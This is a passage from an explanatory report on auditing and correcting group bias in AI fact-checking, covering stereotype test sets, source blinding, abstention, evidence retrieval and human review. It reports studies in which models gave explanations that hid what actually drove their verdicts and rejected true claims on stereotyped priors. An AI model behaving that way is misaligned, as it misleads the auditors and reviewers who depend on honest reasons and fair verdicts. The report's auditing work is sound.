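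The auditor should report the share of true claims rejected for each group, and include enough true claims in the audit to measure it. If 15 true claims were rejected for group B only and 6 for group A only, McNemar's test on the true claims alone would give a p-value of 0.08. With twice as many true claims and the same rates, it would be 0.008.

Other averages can hide the problem too. In Young and Matthews' audit, DeepSeek's ratings matched actual hospital admissions about equally well for men and women, even though changing a patient's gender often changed the rating.

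### Building the stereotype test

The sixth test can use the widespread belief that young drivers cause more crashes than older ones. The auditor writes two police tables for an invented town, one in which drivers under 25 caused more crashes than drivers over 70 and one in which they caused fewer. As in the balanced test set about Magic Johnson, the auditor pairs each table with both claims, that the younger drivers caused more crashes and that they caused fewer, so a claim's wording can't reveal whether it is true. The audit needs many such sets, covering different groups and both flattering and hostile stereotypes.

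The documents must be strong enough to outweigh any reasonable difference in priors. If a claim that fits the stereotype starts with a probability of 0.8 and one that contradicts it starts at 0.2, documents with a likelihood ratio of 100 raise them to 0.998 and 0.96. A system that weighs evidence properly should accept both. If it rejects true claims that contradict the stereotype more often than true claims that fit it, a legitimate base rate does not justify the difference. The auditor can then weaken the documents step by step to measure how much more evidence the system requires for claims that contradict the stereotype.

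### Which corrections researchers have tested

Few of the usual corrections have been tested on group bias in claim verification. The table lists the closest available evidence separately from what is still only proposed.

| Correction | Nearest test | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for plausibility and provenance | Extracting facts first and deciding by a fixed rule, in loans, hiring and similar decisions | Scoring the two separately in claim verification |
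| A stated reason for any low prior | Checks on whether models' reasons explain their verdicts | Requiring a base rate that someone can look up |
| Abstention | Fact-checking with fixed evidence | Monitoring abstention by group |
| Retrieval before rejection | Search, and supplying a missing fact | A ban on "false" verdicts until a search is complete |
| Human review | Experiments on how people use AI verdicts | Review as a remedy for group bias |
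| Hiding the source | Medical triage, product search, drug research | Routine use in claim verification |
| A track record in place of an identity | Feedback on past reports in a game, background texts about news outlets | Showing only the record |

Recording plausibility and provenance separately would let a reviewer see which one led to a rejection. In the closest test of this approach, Basu and Chakraborty had models fill in a form with the relevant facts, then used a fixed rule to make the decision. This reduced decision changes caused by irrelevant details in seven of nine models. The rate of such changes fell from 5.3% to 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but rose from 3.7% to 6.2% for GPT-5.2, probably because GPT-5.2 filled in the form inconsistently.

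Two scores from the same reading may also not be independent, as happened with the Army officers' letters and numbers. To avoid this, one model call could rate the claim without its source, and another could rate the source's record without the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a related division of work. Two model roles proposed quotations for and against a claim, an auditing role judged each quotation without knowing which side had proposed it, and software worked out the verdict. When this procedure reached a verdict, it replaced the verdict of a small judge model, which raised the number of correct answers from 186 to 195 out of 300. Asking the same judge five times and taking the majority verdict gave 196 at a similar cost, so a complicated procedure should have to outperform simple repetition.

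### Reasons, abstention and search

A stated reason is useful only if it explains the verdict, and often it doesn't. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, added false labels to pairs of answers and pairs of stories, then asked six older models to choose one from each pair and explain why. Labels dating one story to 2025 and the other to 1950 moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points towards the newer one, yet its explanations never mentioned the date. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, although the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only three points. That is a net figure, so larger changes could have cancelled out. Even so, an auditor who relied on the explanations would have missed Claude 3 Haiku's bias towards stories labelled as newer and suspected Qwen3 of an ethnic bias that had little net effect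 on its choices.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested reasons more directly. Models gave reasons for rejecting patients from clinical trials, and the researchers edited the medical records so that those reasons no longer applied. The best of the ordinary models changed its decision in only 65% of cases. Another language model checked the edits and may have made mistakes, but the method is well suited to verification because an auditor can remove the stated reason and see whether the verdict changes.

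A system that assigns a low prior should therefore support it with a figure that can be checked, such as "rivers of this size fall this fast on one morning in 1,000", and give the figure's source and the population it covers. If the system can't supply a figure, it should search before making a negative judgment. This would expose many stereotypes, because "people like that don't usually do this" has no figure to support it.

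Abstention prevents some false rejections, but it can also leave claims undecided despite good evidence. All the judges in Pavlíček and colleagues' main test had the relevant evidence, mixed with unrelated passages. A 27-billion-parameter model was right on 156 of the 300 claims, compared with 186 for a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger judges abstained far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide. An auditor should count abstentions for each group separately, since a system could stop rejecting B's true claims and leave them undecided instead.

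The rule for abstaining must also be explicit. The verifier's prompt in *LLMpedia* includes three worked examples of its rule about missing evidence. The researchers warn that without this rule, a simple judge labels too many claims false.

Searching before rejecting a claim can supply facts that a model would otherwise fill in from a stereotype. Song and colleagues found that when a product page did not give a price, agents often assumed that their favoured shop would be cheap. Adding the same price to both products weakened the preference in all five models, by 2.8 to 28.3 points. Telling the agents that the shop had no relation to the price changed the preference by 1.3 points at most. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap worked better, but replaced one preconception with another. Supplying the missing fact is safer, though strong preferences remained, with Qwen3.5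 still choosing the favoured shop more than 93% of the time.

### Hiding the source or showing its record

Removing the source is the most direct way to remove group cues, and it can work very well. When Young and Matthews left out the patient's name, age and gender, the share of ratings that Gemini 3 Flash changed between paired descriptions fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% it changed when asked the same question twice. Its agreement with human triage scores fell by only 2.3%.

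The result depends on which details are removed. DeepSeek's bias against women disappeared under the same treatment, but when the researchers restored only the patient's age, the model again underrated women 1.25 times as often as men. They also cite research in which medication names and the wording of complaints revealed a patient's group. In a news report, place names, job titles and dialect could do the same.

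Blinding shows how much names contribute to a model's answers, even when it doesn't improve them. In *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), hiding the names of genes and other entities changed 16% of a model's top 20 drug targets without changing how many validated targets it found. The University of Zurich's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* (2025) recommends removing identities, running each item with and without a source, scoring against a fixed list of criteria and adding human review. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of AI peer review, also calls for blinding but leaves testing such remedies to later work.

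Hiding the source of a report also hides that source's track record. A report of a two-metre fall in the river has a probability of being true of about 0.90 if it comes from the gauge and 0.08 if it comes from the volunteer. If the verifier knows only that one of the two was watching, and each was equally likely to be, the probability is about 0.15 whichever of them sent the report. The verifier then greatly underrates a report from the gauge and slightly overrates one from the volunteer.

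Replacing a source's identity with their track record could preserve the useful information. The verifier would see, for example, that 90 of a volunteer's 100 reports of sudden falls had proved real, but not the volunteer's name, age or accent. Two volunteers with the same record would then receive the same trust. No one appears to have tested this exact substitution in claim verification. The closest evidence comes from Arnold and colleagues' game with coloured chips, in which feedback on past reports nearly removed the racial gap in most models tested, and from studies in which background checks helped models slightly.

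The record must cover the right kind of claim, which for the volunteer means reported falls rather than all mornings. It must also come from outcomes that someone checked independently, not from past verdicts, which may have been biased. A new source should count as unknown.

A system can also use both versions in sequence, first judging the content with the source hidden and storing the result, then checking the source's record and giving a final verdict. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* describes a strict form of this for grading, in which judges commit to their scores in a tamper-evident log before learning who wrote the answers. An ordinary log would be enough for most newsrooms. A reviewer could use it to see how far each verdict moved when the source was revealed, and to look for groups of sources whose verdicts regularly moved down.

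### How people use AI verdicts

Human review can catch a system's mistakes, but a wrong verdict can also mislead the reviewer. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024), with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines. The AI, ChatGPT 3.5, called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

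The researchers measured how well people told true headlines from false ones by subtracting the share of false headlines they believed from the share of true headlines they believed. Seeing ChatGPT's verdicts did not significantly change this figure, while fact-checks written by people raised it by 18 points. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in it fell by almost 13 points. When its verdict on a false headline was "unsure", belief rose by nine points.

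The last two results rest on only four and two headlines respectively, and the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. ChatGPT 3.5 is also long out of date, and a system that searches would be unsure less often. But the danger remains, because a reader who can't tell which verdicts are wrong has no reason to ignore those. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) also found that ChatGPT's labels strongly affected how accurate people thought headlines were, and that the effect depended partly on each person's politics.

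People may do better when they can inspect the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims with AI verdicts, half of them wrong. Participants could read two evidence documents for each claim in the same window, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Explaining the verdict or why the AI was uncertain did not significantly affect these choices.

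Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, people clicked only 10% to 28% of the time. This difference is a good reason to put evidence beside the verdict. But every participant could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how many more wrong verdicts people would have accepted without them.

Warren and colleagues hid the sources of the documents and told participants to assume that they were reasonably reliable. Many participants still wanted to know where the evidence came from. Some tried to guess the source from the format and language, and some trusted passages more because they contained statistics. Hiding a source can therefore lead people to judge it by its style, which is a weaker guide than its track record and may itself reveal which group the source belongs to.

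Reviewers also make errors. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a review of many experiments, found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news, especially when headlines came with pictures. A reviewer with the same tendency may approve a system's rejections of true claims. Reviewers should therefore see a random sample of accepted and rejected claims, including some that the auditor already knows to be true or false. The auditor should measure the reviewers' errors by group as well.

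*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that people and AI are more accurate together when each judges independently and a rule combines their answers than when people see the AI's advice. One of its datasets came from DeVerna and colleagues' headline experiment. A reviewer can follow the same principle by reading the evidence and recording a verdict before looking at the system's verdict.
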